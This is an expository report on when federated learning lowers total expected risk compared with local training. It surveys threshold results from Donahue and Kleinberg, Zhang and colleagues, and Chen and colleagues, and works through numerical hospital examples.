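# Federated learning versus training alone: individual incentives and total welfare

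## What does federated learning do, and what would count as a gain from it?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stay with the people or organisations who hold them. Each holder trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends only the changes to the model to a central server, which combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), working at Google, introduced the name in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had in mind the private photographs and typed messages on people's phones. Organisations have since adopted the method too. Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, call federated learning among organisations "cross-silo" and put its typical size at 2 to 100 members. The literature calls the data holders clients, players or participants; this report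 uses "agent" for all of them.

Hospitals are the usual example. Boutros (2026) points out in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* that the total number of patients may be large while their records are scattered across many health systems that cannot easily centralise them. A single hospital may see only a handful of patients with a given disease. To predict how such patients will fare, it can train a model on its own few records (local training) or join other hospitals in training a shared model. Joining can be good for that hospital but not for all the hospitals combined, or the reverse.

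### How the server builds a shared model

The standard procedure is Federated Averaging (FedAvg), which McMahan and colleagues proposed in the same paper. It runs in rounds. The server sends the hospitals the current model, which is in effect a long list of numbers called parameters. Each hospital adjusts these numbers by gradient descent, taking many small steps that each reduce the model's errors on the hospital's own records, and returns the adjusted list. The server then takes a weighted average of all the lists and sends it out to start the next round.

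Each hospital's weight is its share of the total records. Suppose three hospitals hold 100, 300 and 600 records and return values of 2, 3 and 4 for one parameter. The server computes 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.5. When the participants are phones, the server picks a random fraction of them in each round, while a small group of hospitals can all take part every time.

Averaging the parameters of neural networks does not always give a sensible model. McMahan and colleagues trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, each on its own 600 images, and averaged them. The average was a bad model when the networks had started from different random parameters, but when they had started from the same ones, it had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either network alone. This is why every round of FedAvg begins with the server sending everyone the same model.

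Keeping the records local does not guarantee privacy. AEPD and EDPS (2025), the data protection authorities of Spain and of the EU institutions, warn that an attacker may be able to infer personal information from the updates, so nobody should assume the updates are anonymous. The rest of the analysis takes the ban on sharing raw data as given and covers only the quality of the resulting models.

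### What the training minimises, and what an agent wants

Some notation is needed, and that of Zhang, Wei and Berry (2021), in *Faithful Edge Federated Learning*, will do. Agent $k$ holds $n_k$ records, which come from a distribution $P_k$. For a hospital, $P_k$ describes the patients who might come through its doors. A loss function $\ell(w, x, y)$ scores how badly a model with parameters $w$ predicts the outcome $y$ of a patient with characteristics $x$. The agent's expected risk is the average loss over its whole distribution:

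$$E_k(w) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_k}\left[\ell(w,x,y)\right]$$

This is the quantity the hospital cares about, because it will use the model on patients it has not yet seen. Unfortunately it cannot compute it, since it does not know $P_k$. What it can compute is the empirical risk, the average loss on the records it already has:

$$F_k(w) = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i=1}^{n_k}\ell(w,x_i,y_i)$$

Federated learning looks for the one $w$ that minimises a weighted sum of the empirical risks,

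$$\min_w \sum_k p_k F_k(w),$$

where the weights $p_k$ add up to one. FedAvg sets $p_k = n_k/n$, with $n$ the total number of records, so a hospital with 600 of 1,000 records carries 60% of the weight. Other weights are possible, and the choice affects who gains.

In local training, agent $k$ minimises $F_k$ alone and uses the result, $w_k^L$. To decide whether the shared model is better for it, the agent should compare the two models' *expected* risks on its own distribution. Comparing their empirical risks on the agent's own records would be biased, because $w_k^L$ minimises that risk and no shared model could have a lower one.

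### Less noise, more mismatch

A model trained on few records partly fits the chance variation in them. If two of a hospital's five patients happened to recover unusually fast, its local model will be too optimistic about the next fifty. Adding records from other hospitals reduces the effect of this variation, which is the only statistical reason for pooling.

A shared model can be less accurate for each hospital when their patients really do differ. Imagine two hospitals of equal size whose patients stay 4 and 8 days on average after the same operation. With enough records, a shared estimate will settle near 6 days, which is 2 days wrong for both, and more records will not reduce that error. A richer model could avoid it if the records showed why the stays differ, for example because one hospital takes older patients, so the problem comes from differences that the model's inputs don't capture.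 Avent and colleagues find that federated learning clearly has the edge when local datasets are small and all come from the same distribution, while local models do much better when the agents' data directly contradict one another. Most real groups presumably lie somewhere between these extremes and have to weigh the benefit of more data against the error from combining data that differ.

*Model-sharing Games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2020) presents a model in which one can do this exactly. Each agent wants to estimate its own true mean, such as a hospital's average length of stay after an operation. The agent sees only noisy samples, one per patient in the hospital example, and the true means differ between agents. In local training, each agent averages its own samples. The shared model is the average of these local averages, weighted by sample size, as in FedAvg.

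Two parameters describe the setting:

- $\mu_e$ is the average sampling variance: how widely single samples scatter around the true mean of the agent they come from.
- $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the true means between agents, and so measures heterogeneity.

Donahue and Kleinberg use $\mu_e = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$ in their examples, and all the numerical examples below use the same values. If the unit is days, a patient typically deviates from their own hospital's mean by about 3.2 days (the square root of 10), and a hospital's mean typically deviates from the overall mean by about 1 day.

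In these examples, "error" means the expected squared distance between an agent's estimate and its true mean. Expected risk on fresh patients would be higher by 10 in every case, because individual patients' stays vary around the mean. This increase does not change whether training together or apart is better, but it makes the gains a smaller proportion of total loss.

If three hospitals have 5 records each, training alone gives each an error of 10/5 = 2. A shared model lowers the error to 1.33, of which 0.67 is sampling noise and 0.67 is mismatch between the hospital's own mean and the group's. With 25 records each, the error from training alone is only 0.4. Sharing reduces the noise to 0.13, but the mismatch stays at 0.67 because more records don't bring the hospitals' true means closer together. The shared model's error is therefore 0.8, twice the error of training alone. Sharing helps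 these hospitals only when they have little data.

These errors are averages over the possible true means as well as the possible samples, because an agent is assumed to know how many records it has but not how unusual its patients are. A hospital whose mean is far from the others' may do much worse with the shared model than these figures suggest, as Donahue and Kleinberg caution.

### Good for each, or good for all

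There are two standard ways to judge an arrangement from the agents' errors. An arrangement is *individually rational* if it leaves no agent worse off than its outside option, which here is local training. It is *socially efficient* if it has the lowest total risk of all the arrangements compared. Zhang and colleagues list these as separate goals for a federated system, calling them "voluntary participation" and "efficiency".

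An agent's gain from federated learning depends on the outside option it is measured against. Alkarmi, Chen and Liu (2026), in *Understanding Federated Learning Through the Lens of Mechanism Design*, note that earlier work on one such scheme required only that an agent's benefit, net of costs, not be negative. That requirement is weak, because a hospital could benefit from the shared model and still have done better by training alone. They argue for local training as the natural benchmark, since a hospital can always train on its own records.

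Three hospitals can arrange themselves in five ways: all together, all apart, or any two together with the third alone. The table compares arrangements with all five, and the total counts every hospital equally.

| | Socially efficient | Not socially efficient |
|---|---|---|
| **Individually rational** | Hospitals with 5 records each all train together. Each has an error of 1.33 instead of 2. The total, 4, is the lowest possible. | The same hospitals, but only two train together. Their errors are 1.5 each and the third's is still 2. Nobody loses, but the total is 5 when it could be 4. |
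| **Not individually rational** | Hospitals with 2, 8 and 20 records all train together. Their errors are 1.72, 1.32 and 0.52, against 5, 1.25 and 0.5 alone. The total, 3.56, is the lowest possible, yet the two larger hospitals lose. | Hospitals with 25 records each all train together. Each has an error of 0.8 instead of 0.4, and the total is 2.4 when it could be 1.2. |

The figures for equal hospitals are Donahue and Kleinberg's, and those for unequal hospitals follow from their error formula. If the only alternative to the full group were for everyone to train alone, the top right cell would be empty, because when no agent is worse off than alone, total error cannot be higher than when everyone trains alone, whatever the weights. An individually rational arrangement can be wasteful only when some third arrangement has a lower total error.

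When the three hospitals have 2, 8 and 20 records, the smallest gains far more from full participation than the other two lose. But the largest hospital would do slightly better by leaving, so full participation is not a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no agent can do better by changing only its own choice. Its departure would also have an externality, an effect on others that the agent making the choice does not itself bear. The smallest hospital's error would rise from 1.72 to 2.28, while the middle one's would fall from 1.32 to 1.08. The total error would rise to 3.86, while the hospital that left would reduce its own error by only 0.02. This total counts hospitals equally. If their errors are weighted by their number of records, the total is lowest when the largest hospital stays out.

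Even for a single agent, "gain" can mean more than one thing. *A Non-parametric View of FedAvg and FedProx (2021)* defines an agent's "federation gain" as the risk of the best local estimator divided by the risk of the shared model, so a value above 1 is an improvement. From the errors in the table, this ratio is about 2.9 for the smallest hospital and 0.96 for the largest. Ratios are convenient for comparing agents with very different amounts of data, but adding them does not give the total gain. Judging the total requires the differences between each agent's local and shared risk.

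The errors above are for finished models, but training takes many rounds, and an agent can be worse off along the way. In *Pathwise Individual Rationality in Federated Learning*, Meghrazi, Parthasarathy and Perrault (2026) tracked each agent's cumulative gain or loss relative to local training, including the burden of contributing to the shared model. In one existing incentive scheme, between 79% and 100% of the agents still had a cumulative loss after 200 rounds. Some of this is an artefact of the benchmark, which assumes that agents have a fully trained local model from the first round and leaves out the burden of training it. Still, an agent that needs a usable model soon, or doubts that the others will stay to the end, has reason to care about its gains and losses during training.

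## When does one shared model lower the total expected risk?

Sharing a model lowers the total error for three hospitals with 5 records each but raises it for three hospitals with 25 records each, so the effect reverses somewhere between 5 and 25 records. A shared model lowers the total risk when the agents differ from one another by less than the noise in what each would learn alone. Researchers have reached this rule in three ways. One gives exact numbers but covers only averages and linear regression. The other two cover a much wider class of models but don't give the exact turning point.

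Any such rule depends on how one adds up the agents' risks. Unless stated otherwise, the totals below weight each agent by its share of the records, as FedAvg does. For hospitals, this counts every patient equally if future patients are split among the hospitals in the same proportions as past ones. $K$ is the number of agents and $N$ is the total number of records. When all agents hold the same number of records, that number is $n$.

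### An exact threshold for averages

In the model of Donahue and Kleinberg, each hospital estimates its own average length of stay. If a group of hospitals shares one estimate, the expected error of hospital $j$ is

$$\text{err}_j = \frac{\mu_e}{N} + \sigma^2\,\frac{\sum_{i\neq j} n_i^2 + (N-n_j)^2}{N^2}$$

The term $\mu_e/N$ is sampling noise, and the rest is mismatch. Without sampling noise, the shared estimate would be an average of the hospitals' true means, in which hospital $j$'s own mean has weight $n_j/N$. This average would still miss hospital $j$'s mean for two reasons. The other hospitals' means vary around the overall mean, which produces the sum of $n_i^2$. Hospital $j$'s own mean also varies, which adds more error when the other hospitals have more weight and produces $(N-n_j)^2$.

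Donahue and Kleinberg assume that each agent's true mean and sampling variance are drawn independently from one common distribution. The shape of that distribution doesn't matter. They need their formula to be exact, as it is, because upper bounds on the errors alone can't prove that an arrangement has the lowest total error.

To get the total, multiply each hospital's error by its number of records and add up the results. The algebra is kind here: much of the mismatch cancels, and Donahue and Kleinberg (2021), in *Optimality and Stability in Federated Learning*, arrive at

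$$\sum_j n_j\,\text{err}_j = \mu_e + \sigma^2\left(N - \frac{\sum_i n_i^2}{N}\right)$$

A hospital that trains alone has an error of $\mu_e/n_j$, so it adds $\mu_e$ to the total however many records it has, and $K$ hospitals training alone have a total of $K\mu_e$. Sharing one model reduces the error from noise by $(K-1)\mu_e$ and adds $\sigma^2(N - \sum_i n_i^2/N)$ from mismatch. Divided by $N$, this added error is $\sigma^2$ times the probability that two records, each picked at random from the whole pool, belong to different hospitals.

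With $\mu_e = 10$ and $\sigma^2 = 1$ as before, three hospitals with 5 records each have a total expected risk of 30 if they train alone and 10 + (15 − 5) = 20 if they share a model. With 25 records each, the total is 30 alone and 10 + (75 − 25) = 60 together. The total for training alone is the same in both cases because a hospital with five times the records has a fifth of the error and five times the weight. Dividing these totals by the total number of records gives the errors per hospital found earlier.

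When all hospitals hold $n$ records, the mismatch cost simplifies to $\sigma^2 n(K-1)$. Sharing lowers the total if

$$(K-1)\,\mu_e > (K-1)\,\sigma^2 n, \qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad n < \frac{\mu_e}{\sigma^2}$$

The number of hospitals cancels. In the running example the threshold is 10 records, whether there are three hospitals or three thousand.

This may seem odd, since a bigger group has less sampling noise. But a bigger group also leaves each hospital with a smaller share in the common estimate, and the two effects grow in step. One can see this by rewriting the error of a single hospital in a group of equals:

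$$\text{err} = \frac{1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mu_e}{n} + \frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\sigma^2$$

The shared model's expected error is a weighted average of the local error $\mu_e/n$ and the heterogeneity $\sigma^2$, and adding hospitals moves it towards $\sigma^2$. For hospitals with 5 records each, the error falls to 1.1 in a group of ten and 1.01 in a group of a hundred, but it never falls below 1, however many hospitals join. For hospitals with 25 records each, it rises to 0.94 and 0.99 in groups of the same sizes. With 10 records each, the error is 1 in every arrangement, so no hospital has a reason to prefer one over another.

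Unequal sizes make sharing somewhat more likely to lower this total. The hospitals with 2, 8 and 20 records hold 10 on average, which is exactly the threshold, yet sharing lowers their total from 30 to 24.4.

A group can use the threshold without knowing $\mu_e$ and $\sigma^2$ precisely, as long as it knows which side of the ratio it is on. If hospitals differed half as much, with $\sigma^2 = 0.5$, the threshold would be 20 records instead of 10, but a group with 5 records per hospital would be below it in both cases.

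Far from the threshold, however, the wrong choice greatly increases total expected risk. Three hospitals with 1,000 records each would have a total of 2,010 together and 30 alone, a 67-fold difference. A thousand hospitals with one record each would have a total of 10,000 alone and 1,009 together. Donahue and Kleinberg prove that there is no upper limit on how many times worse than the best arrangement either local training or the full group can be.

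Most models predict from several characteristics rather than just report an average. Donahue and Kleinberg extend their formula to linear regression, where a hospital might predict length of stay from $D$ patient characteristics such as age and blood pressure. When there are many more records than characteristics, the errors keep the same form, with $\mu_e$ replaced by $D\mu_e$ and $\sigma^2$ by a sum over the characteristics of how much their coefficients vary between hospitals. With five characteristics and a sum of 1, the threshold rises from 10 records to approximately 50, and their exact formula for normally distributed characteristics gives 56. A model with more characteristics takes more data to learn alone, so sharing remains worthwhile at larger numbers of records. But if each of the five coefficients varied between hospitals as much as the single mean did, the sum would be 5 and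 the approximate threshold would return to 10.

### Bounds for a wider class of models

Exact formulas are not available for most models, so Zhang and colleagues derive upper bounds on the total risk with and without sharing and compare those. They assume that the loss is smooth, meaning that its gradient does not change abruptly as the parameters change. They also assume that it is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere at least as steeply as a parabola with curvature $\mu$, so there is a single best model. Ridge regression and logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients meet both assumptions, but neural networks do not.

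Both bounds concern excess risk, which is the risk beyond what each agent would have with the best possible model for its own distribution. Write $w_k^L$ for agent $k$'s local model, $w^o$ for the shared one, $p_k$ for the agents' weights and $\bar P = \sum_j p_j P_j$ for the weighted average of their distributions. With probability at least $1-\delta$, local training satisfies

$$\sum_k p_k\left[E_k(w_k^L) - \min_w E_k(w)\right] \le c\sum_k \frac{p_k}{n_k}$$

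and, likewise with probability at least $1-\delta$, federated training satisfies

$$\sum_k p_k\left[E_k(w^o) - \min_w E_k(w)\right] \le c\sum_k \frac{p_k^2}{n_k} + 2\sum_k p_k\left\lVert P_k - \bar P\right\rVert$$

The constant is $c = L_\ell^2\, d\log(2Kd/\delta)/(4\mu)$, where $d$ is the number of parameters and $L_\ell$ is the largest gradient any single record can produce at the trained model. It is larger when the model has more parameters or the loss has a flatter minimum, because chance variation can then move the result more easily.

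The terms with $c$ are the noise. Under FedAvg's weights, $p_k = n_k/N$, they simplify to $cK/N$ for local training and $c/N$ for the shared model, however the records are spread over the agents. The shared model therefore reduces noise by $c(K-1)/N$, which differs only in the constant from Donahue and Kleinberg's noise reduction per record, $\mu_e(K-1)/N$.

The remaining term is mismatch. The distance $\lVert P_k - \bar P\rVert$ is the sum, over all possible records, of the absolute differences between the agent's distribution and the average distribution. It is 0 if the two distributions coincide and 2 if they do not overlap. Zhang and colleagues call an agent typical if this distance is small.

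The noise terms come from an argument about gradients. Training ends where the average gradient on the agents' records is zero. If there are many records, the gradient over the whole distribution should also be close to zero, because Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of bounded random quantities strays from its expected value. Under strong convexity, a small gradient implies a small excess risk. This argument has a gap, because it applies Hoeffding's inequality at the trained model, which depends on the records. Using the gradient at the best possible model, which doesn't depend on the records, fixes this, and the bounds keep their form with a larger constant.

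The mismatch term has a factor of 2 because the proof switches between the agent's own distribution and the average one twice, once to compare the shared model's risk under both and once to compare the lowest achievable risks. Each switch changes the result by at most the distance between the distributions, but only if losses lie between 0 and 1, a condition that Zhang and colleagues do not state. If losses could be as high as 5, the mismatch term would have to be five times as large.

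For agents of equal size and weight, the two bounds differ by

$$\frac{c(K-1)}{N} - \frac{2}{K}\sum_k\left\lVert P_k - \bar P\right\rVert$$

This is the local bound minus the federated bound, so a positive value favours the shared model. In the text, Zhang and colleagues describe the subtraction the other way round, which would reverse the meaning of the sign, but the conclusions they draw from the formula are correct.

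If 10 agents have 50 records each and $c$ is 10, the noise term is 10/50 = 0.2 for local training and 10/500 = 0.02 for the shared model, a reduction of 0.18. (Three parameters, gradients no longer than 1, $\mu = 0.5$ and a failure probability of 5% would give roughly this value of $c$.) The shared model has the lower bound only if twice the average distance is below 0.18, so the average distance must be below 0.09, which is a demanding condition. If the hospitals differed only in their share of older patients, and this share was 50% overall, they would reach the limit when a typical hospital's share differed from 50% by 4.5 percentage points.

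Zhang and colleagues conclude from the formula that federated learning is more likely to have the smaller bound when there are many agents. This appears to contradict Donahue and Kleinberg's threshold, which does not depend on the number of agents. The conclusions differ because the two analyses hold different quantities fixed. The table gives the noise saving for $c = 10$, ignoring the slow growth of $c$ with the number of agents.

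| Number of agents | Saving with 50 records per agent | Saving with 500 records in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 0.198 | 1.98 |

Adding agents favours federation mainly when a fixed number of records is split among them. Each agent then has fewer records, eventually too few to train a good model alone, so the agents benefit from federation because data is scarce rather than because there are many of them. If each new agent instead brings its own 50 records, the saving can never exceed 0.2, and ten agents already achieve most of that. Mismatch can also grow with the group, because each agent's own distribution makes up a smaller share of the average.

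### What the comparison of bounds leaves open

An upper bound only limits how high a risk can be, so two risks may be in the opposite order from their bounds, as Zhang and colleagues point out. They defend comparing the bounds as practical because agents do not know their own distributions but may have some idea of how typical they are, and could reasonably decide on that basis.

Still, the comparison is uneven because its mismatch term is larger than necessary. When losses lie between 0 and 1, two expected losses can differ by at most half the distance between the distributions, so a slightly more careful argument halves the term. In the example with ten agents, this would raise the limit on the average distance from 0.09 to 0.18 without any change in the agents or their data.

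The distance can also be large when one model would suit all the agents. Suppose one hospital treats only patients under 60 and another of equal size treats only patients over 60. Their distributions do not overlap, so each is at a distance of 1 from the average, and the mismatch term is 2, the largest possible value for two equal agents. But if the same formula relates age to length of stay in both hospitals, a shared model that uses this formula suits both perfectly. Differences in the agents' data are therefore only a rough guide to whether they need different models, which is what matters for the shared model.

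The bounds are also of little use for large models. With a million parameters and the other values unchanged, $c$ would be about 10 million. The agents would need that many records in total to bring the shared model's noise term down to 1, the highest loss possible under the argument's assumptions.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues found a turning point like the one the formula predicts. They divided 10,000 images of handwritten digits among ten agents and gave each agent extra images of one digit. Local training became the better choice once that digit made up about 24% of an agent's images, compared with 10% in an even split. The turning point would probably have been higher in a fairer comparison, because Zhang and colleagues counted their incentive scheme's payments as part of the shared model's cost and measured losses on the training images, which favors local models.

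### A guarantee in both directions

To find out whether a low upper bound reflects a low risk, one needs a lower bound as well. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *A Theorem of the Alternative for Personalized Federated Learning*, supply one. They measure heterogeneity by how far apart the agents' best models are, which avoids the problem with the two hospitals that treat different age groups. If $w_k^*$ is the best model for agent $k$ and $\bar w$ the average of these models, weighted by the agents' records, then

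$$R^2 = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k n_k \lVert w_k^* - \bar w\rVert^2$$

Chen and colleagues compare training methods by *minimax* optimality. They judge each method by the problem on which it does worst, among all problems with given numbers of agents and records and heterogeneity up to a given limit. A method is minimax optimal if no other method has a better worst case. They use a looser version, optimality "up to constants", which also allows a worst case that is higher by a fixed factor that does not grow with the number of agents or records.

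Leaving out such factors, they prove three things about the total excess risk:

- Every method, however clever, has a worst case of at least $1/N + \min(R^2, K/N)$.
- FedAvg has an excess risk of at most $1/N + R^2$.
- Local training has an excess risk of at most $K/N$.

The guarantee for FedAvg matches the lower bound when $R^2$ is below $K/N$, and the guarantee for local training matches it when $R^2$ is above $K/N$. (Chen and colleagues write $m$ for the number of agents, so their threshold is $m/N$.) One of the two simplest methods is therefore always minimax optimal up to constants, meaning that no method can improve on its worst-case risk by more than a constant factor. Near the threshold, both methods are optimal in this sense.

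If 100 agents have 50 records each, then $1/N = 0.0002$ and $K/N = 0.02$. The following figures assume that the omitted factors are all 1. When $R^2 = 0.005$, the guarantee is 0.0052 for FedAvg and 0.02 for local training, and the lower bound on any method's worst case is 0.0052. When $R^2 = 0.1$, the guarantee rises to 0.1002 for FedAvg and stays at 0.02 for local training, and the lower bound rises to 0.0202.

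The $1/N$ term in the lower bound reflects the limit on what agents could learn from $N$ records even if they were all identical. The other agents' data can help estimate the average model, but in the worst case they contain no information about how agent $k$'s best model differs from it. Agent $k$ can either accept the average model, with an error of about $R^2$, or fit its own model to its own records, with an error of about $1/n$, which equals $K/N$ when all agents have the same number of records. In the worst case, its error is therefore at least on the order of the smaller of these two.

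The theorem requires the loss to be bounded, smooth and strongly convex, and the range of possible parameters to be limited. The agents must hold roughly equal numbers of records, though only the lower bound needs this, and there must not be too many agents relative to the number of records per agent. Chen and colleagues prove a similar result for each agent separately, if every agent's best model is within a distance $R$ of the average. Without that condition, a low total risk guarantees little to a small agent, because one that holds 1% of the records could have up to 100 times the average excess risk.

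The three analyses compare as follows for agents of equal size, where $\bar D$ is the average distance of the agents' distributions from $\bar P$.

| | Noise alone | Noise together | Mismatch | A shared model is favoured if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donahue and Kleinberg | $\mu_e/n$ | $\mu_e/(Kn)$ | $\sigma^2(K-1)/K$ | $\sigma^2 < \mu_e/n$ |
| Zhang and colleagues | $c/n$ | $c/(Kn)$ | $2\bar D$ | $2\bar D < c(K-1)/(Kn)$ |
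| Chen and colleagues | order of $1/n$ | order of $1/(Kn)$ | order of $R^2$ | $R^2$ is below the order of $1/n$ |

In every row, whether one shared model lowers the total expected risk depends on how heterogeneity compares with the noise of local training, which is inversely proportional to the number of records per agent. This agreement across quite different methods is good evidence for the general rule. It does not help much with a specific decision, because only Donahue and Kleinberg's threshold gives a number that a hospital can compare with its own record count.

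The missing constants matter for the three hospitals with 5 records each. Their $R^2$ averages 0.67, while $1/n$ is 0.2, so taking the condition of Chen and colleagues literally would mean training alone, with errors of 2 instead of 1.33. $R^2$ should be compared with $\mu_e/n$, which is also 2. The theorem is not wrong, since it ignores fixed factors such as the 10 here, but between 1 and 10 records per hospital, that factor determines whether sharing a model is better.

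### Test both, keep the better

A group does not need to know $R^2$ or the constants to apply the theorem. Chen and colleagues suggest training both the shared model and the local models, measuring their errors on test data, and using whichever has the lower error. This rule is minimax optimal up to constants because one of the two options always is.

The rule is practical because it replaces a guess about heterogeneity with a measurement. However, agents can't train on the records they set aside for testing, and the agents with the fewest records, for which sharing matters most, are least able to spare any. Estimating the total risk is easier than estimating each agent's risk, because the agents can add up their test results without exchanging records, and chance errors in the individual results then partly cancel.

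The rule also assumes that the group can measure how good a model is. This is easy when the task is to predict something that later becomes known, such as the length of a stay. When the task is to find structure in data with no right answers, the group would have to estimate $R^2$ instead, and Chen and colleagues leave open how to do that.

They also warn against concluding that FedAvg and local training are all anyone needs. At the threshold in the hospital example, where each hospital has 10 records, training together and training apart both give an error of 1. If there are many hospitals and each uses the best mix of its local estimate and the shared one, Donahue and Kleinberg's formulas give an error of 0.5. Any hospital would want a method that halves its error, even if that method is "no better up to constants".

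A worst case can be unrepresentative, too. Zhao, Wang and Lin (2023), in *The Aggregation–Heterogeneity Trade-off in Federated Learning*, object that $R^2$ summarises all differences between agents in a single number and so misses any pattern in them. Suppose 50 hospitals have a true mean of 4 days and 50 others a true mean of 8, with 25 records each. A model shared by all has an error of about 4, local training one of 0.4, and a separate model for each half one of 0.008. Choosing the better of the two baselines would forgo nearly all of the possible gain, at least if the hospitals know which half they belong to. (Zhao and colleagues state the theorem of Chen and colleagues the wrong way round, with FedAvg optimal when heterogeneity is *high*. Their own analysis does not depend on this.)

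### Does the rule hold for neural networks?

The general results depend most on strong convexity, an assumption that does not hold for neural networks. Recent research has made some progress on this problem, mostly indirectly.

Yu, He and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Statistical Accuracy-Communication Trade-off in Personalized Federated Learning with Minimax Guarantees*, study a method in between the two baselines. Each agent trains its own model but incurs a penalty for differing from a common one. With a very high penalty, the method becomes FedAvg, and with no penalty, it becomes local training. Chen and colleagues had suspected that a method of this kind was minimax optimal but could not prove it for intermediate levels of heterogeneity. Yu and colleagues prove it for all levels, for agents of equal size. The excess error is again of the order of $1/N + \min(R^2, 1/n)$. The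 recommended penalty is high when $R^2$ is below $1/n$ and low when it is above, so the strategy changes at the same threshold as before, even though the penalty can vary continuously.

The proof still requires strong convexity, so Yu and colleagues also ran the method on convolutional neural networks, which are widely used to recognise images. They report that the results agreed with the theory. This is encouraging, but a few experiments cannot establish where the threshold lies for networks in general, or even that each network has just one.

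*Widening the Network* takes a more direct approach.

*Widening the Network Mitigates the Impact of Data Heterogeneity on FedAvg* (2025) proves that differences between the agents' data do less harm to both training and generalisation as a network's layers become wider, meaning that each layer has more units. The proof applies to networks with several layers and more parameters than they need to fit their data. The harm shrinks because extremely wide networks behave almost like linear models during training, and averaging the parameters of linear models is harmless, unlike averaging those of ordinary networks.

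Wider layers reduce the harm that arises when agents' training runs drift apart between rounds. The natural benchmark for that harm is a network trained on all the data in one place, rather than local training. Wider layers don't remove the obstacle that the threshold describes, because they cannot correct for differences between hospitals that the records do not explain. For networks, the general rule remains plausible but unproved, and the safest way to apply it is still to train both shared and local models and compare them on test data.

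## Which agents gain, and does the verdict depend on how their losses are added up?

A shared model can lower the total risk and still be worse for some agents than training alone. Zhang and colleagues therefore also bound the risk of each single agent. With probability at least $1-\delta$, local training gives agent $k$

$$E_k(w_k^L) - \min_w E_k(w) \le \frac{c_1}{n_k}$$

and, likewise with probability at least $1-\delta$, the shared model gives it

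$$E_k(w^o) - \min_w E_k(w) \le c_1\sum_j \frac{p_j^2}{n_j} + 2\left\lVert P_k - \bar P\right\rVert$$

The constant $c_1$ is the same as $c$ in the bounds on the total, except that its logarithm does not include the number of agents, because the bound has to hold for only one agent. The noise term is the same for every member of the group, since they all use the same model, and it equals $c_1/N$ under FedAvg's weights. The mismatch term differs between agents and is small for a typical agent. These per-agent bounds also have the weaknesses of the bounds on the total.

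### Large agents and unusual agents

Going by the bounds, agent $k$ should join if

$$2\left\lVert P_k - \bar P\right\rVert < c_1\left(\frac{1}{n_k} - \frac{1}{N}\right)$$

Zhang and colleagues conclude that federated learning discourages atypical agents with large datasets from joining. Joining barely reduces noise for an agent that already holds nearly all the records, so even a slight mismatch is enough to keep it out. Suppose $c_1$ is 10 and a group has 1,000 records. A hospital with 50 of them should join if its distance from the average distribution is below 0.095. For a hospital with 500, the limit is 0.005.

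The share of the records matters less than this suggests, however. The average distribution includes the agent's own, so an agent with half the records is automatically close to the average. If one measures its distance from the average of the *other* agents instead, written $\bar P_{-k}$, both sides of the condition contain the factor $1 - n_k/N$. It cancels, which leaves

$$\left\lVert P_k - \bar P_{-k}\right\rVert < \frac{c_1}{2n_k}$$

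The size of the group cancels out, as it did in the threshold for equal hospitals. On this reading, having many records of its own and patients unlike everyone else's should keep a hospital out of the federation, however many records the others hold.

Agents of the same size can gain or lose depending only on how typical they are. Suppose three hospitals have 5 records each, and their true mean stays are 5, 5 and 7 days. Alone, each has an error of 2. The shared estimate centres on 5.67 days, which gives the two typical hospitals an error of 1.11 and the third an error of 2.44. The third hospital would have done better alone, although a hospital that didn't know how unusual it was would expect an error of 1.33 from sharing.

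Zhang and colleagues illustrate the effect with two agents who hold 50 and 400 records. Both agents' outcomes follow the same straight line plus random noise, but they shift the smaller agent's noise upwards by 0.1 or by 2. They then vary how much the smaller agent's updates count in training. With the shift of 0.1, this agent does best when its updates count slightly more than normal, so ordinary federated learning suits it fairly well. With the shift of 2, it does best when its updates count infinitely more, which amounts to training alone. The agent that would rather leave is the smaller one, so the example supports the claim about typicality but does not test the claim about size.

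### Two agents always agree

The bounds suggest that two agents could easily disagree about whether to train together, because the distance between them is the same for both but the agent with more records has a stricter limit on it. With 50 and 400 records and $c_1 = 10$, the limits are 0.1 and 0.0125, so at any distance in between, only the agent with 50 records should want to share.

For averages, this disagreement cannot happen. If one subtracts the shared error from the local error in Donahue and Kleinberg's exact formula, the two agents' expected gains are

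$$\text{gain}_1 = \frac{n_2}{n_1 N}\left(\mu_e - \sigma^2\,\frac{2n_1n_2}{n_1+n_2}\right), \qquad \text{gain}_2 = \frac{n_1}{n_2 N}\left(\mu_e - \sigma^2\,\frac{2n_1n_2}{n_1+n_2}\right)$$

The brackets are identical, so the gains have the same sign. Both agents gain exactly when

$$\frac{2n_1n_2}{n_1+n_2} < \frac{\mu_e}{\sigma^2}$$

The left-hand side is the harmonic mean of the two record counts, and the right-hand side is 10 in the running example. *Fairness in model-sharing games* (Donahue and Kleinberg, 2021) lists errors for pairs in which one agent has 6 records, and these errors fit the rule.

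| Records | Harmonic mean | Errors alone | Errors together | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 20 | 9.2 | 1.67 and 0.500 | 1.57 and 0.491 | Both gain |
| 6 and 30 | 10 | 1.67 and 0.333 | 1.67 and 0.333 | Both break even |
| 6 and 40 | 10.4 | 1.67 and 0.250 | 1.73 and 0.251 | Both lose |

A harmonic mean is always less than twice the smaller number, so a hospital with 5 records or fewer is a useful partner for a hospital of any size. But the two partners' gains differ by a factor of $(n_2/n_1)^2$. When hospitals with 6 and 20 records pair up, the smaller one gains about 11 times as much.

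The two agents agree because the larger one gains less from noise reduction but also has much less mismatch. The shared estimate lies close to its own, and mismatch grows with the square of that distance. The bounds treat mismatch as proportional to the distance, which overstates the larger agent's reason to refuse.

The agents still agree on whether to federate when they know how different they are. If their true means differ by a known amount $\Delta$, both gain exactly when $\Delta^2 < \mu_e(1/n_1 + 1/n_2)$. For the agents with 50 and 400 records, the limit is a shift of very roughly 0.2, ignoring the slope of the line. At a shift of 2, the larger agent should also want to train alone.

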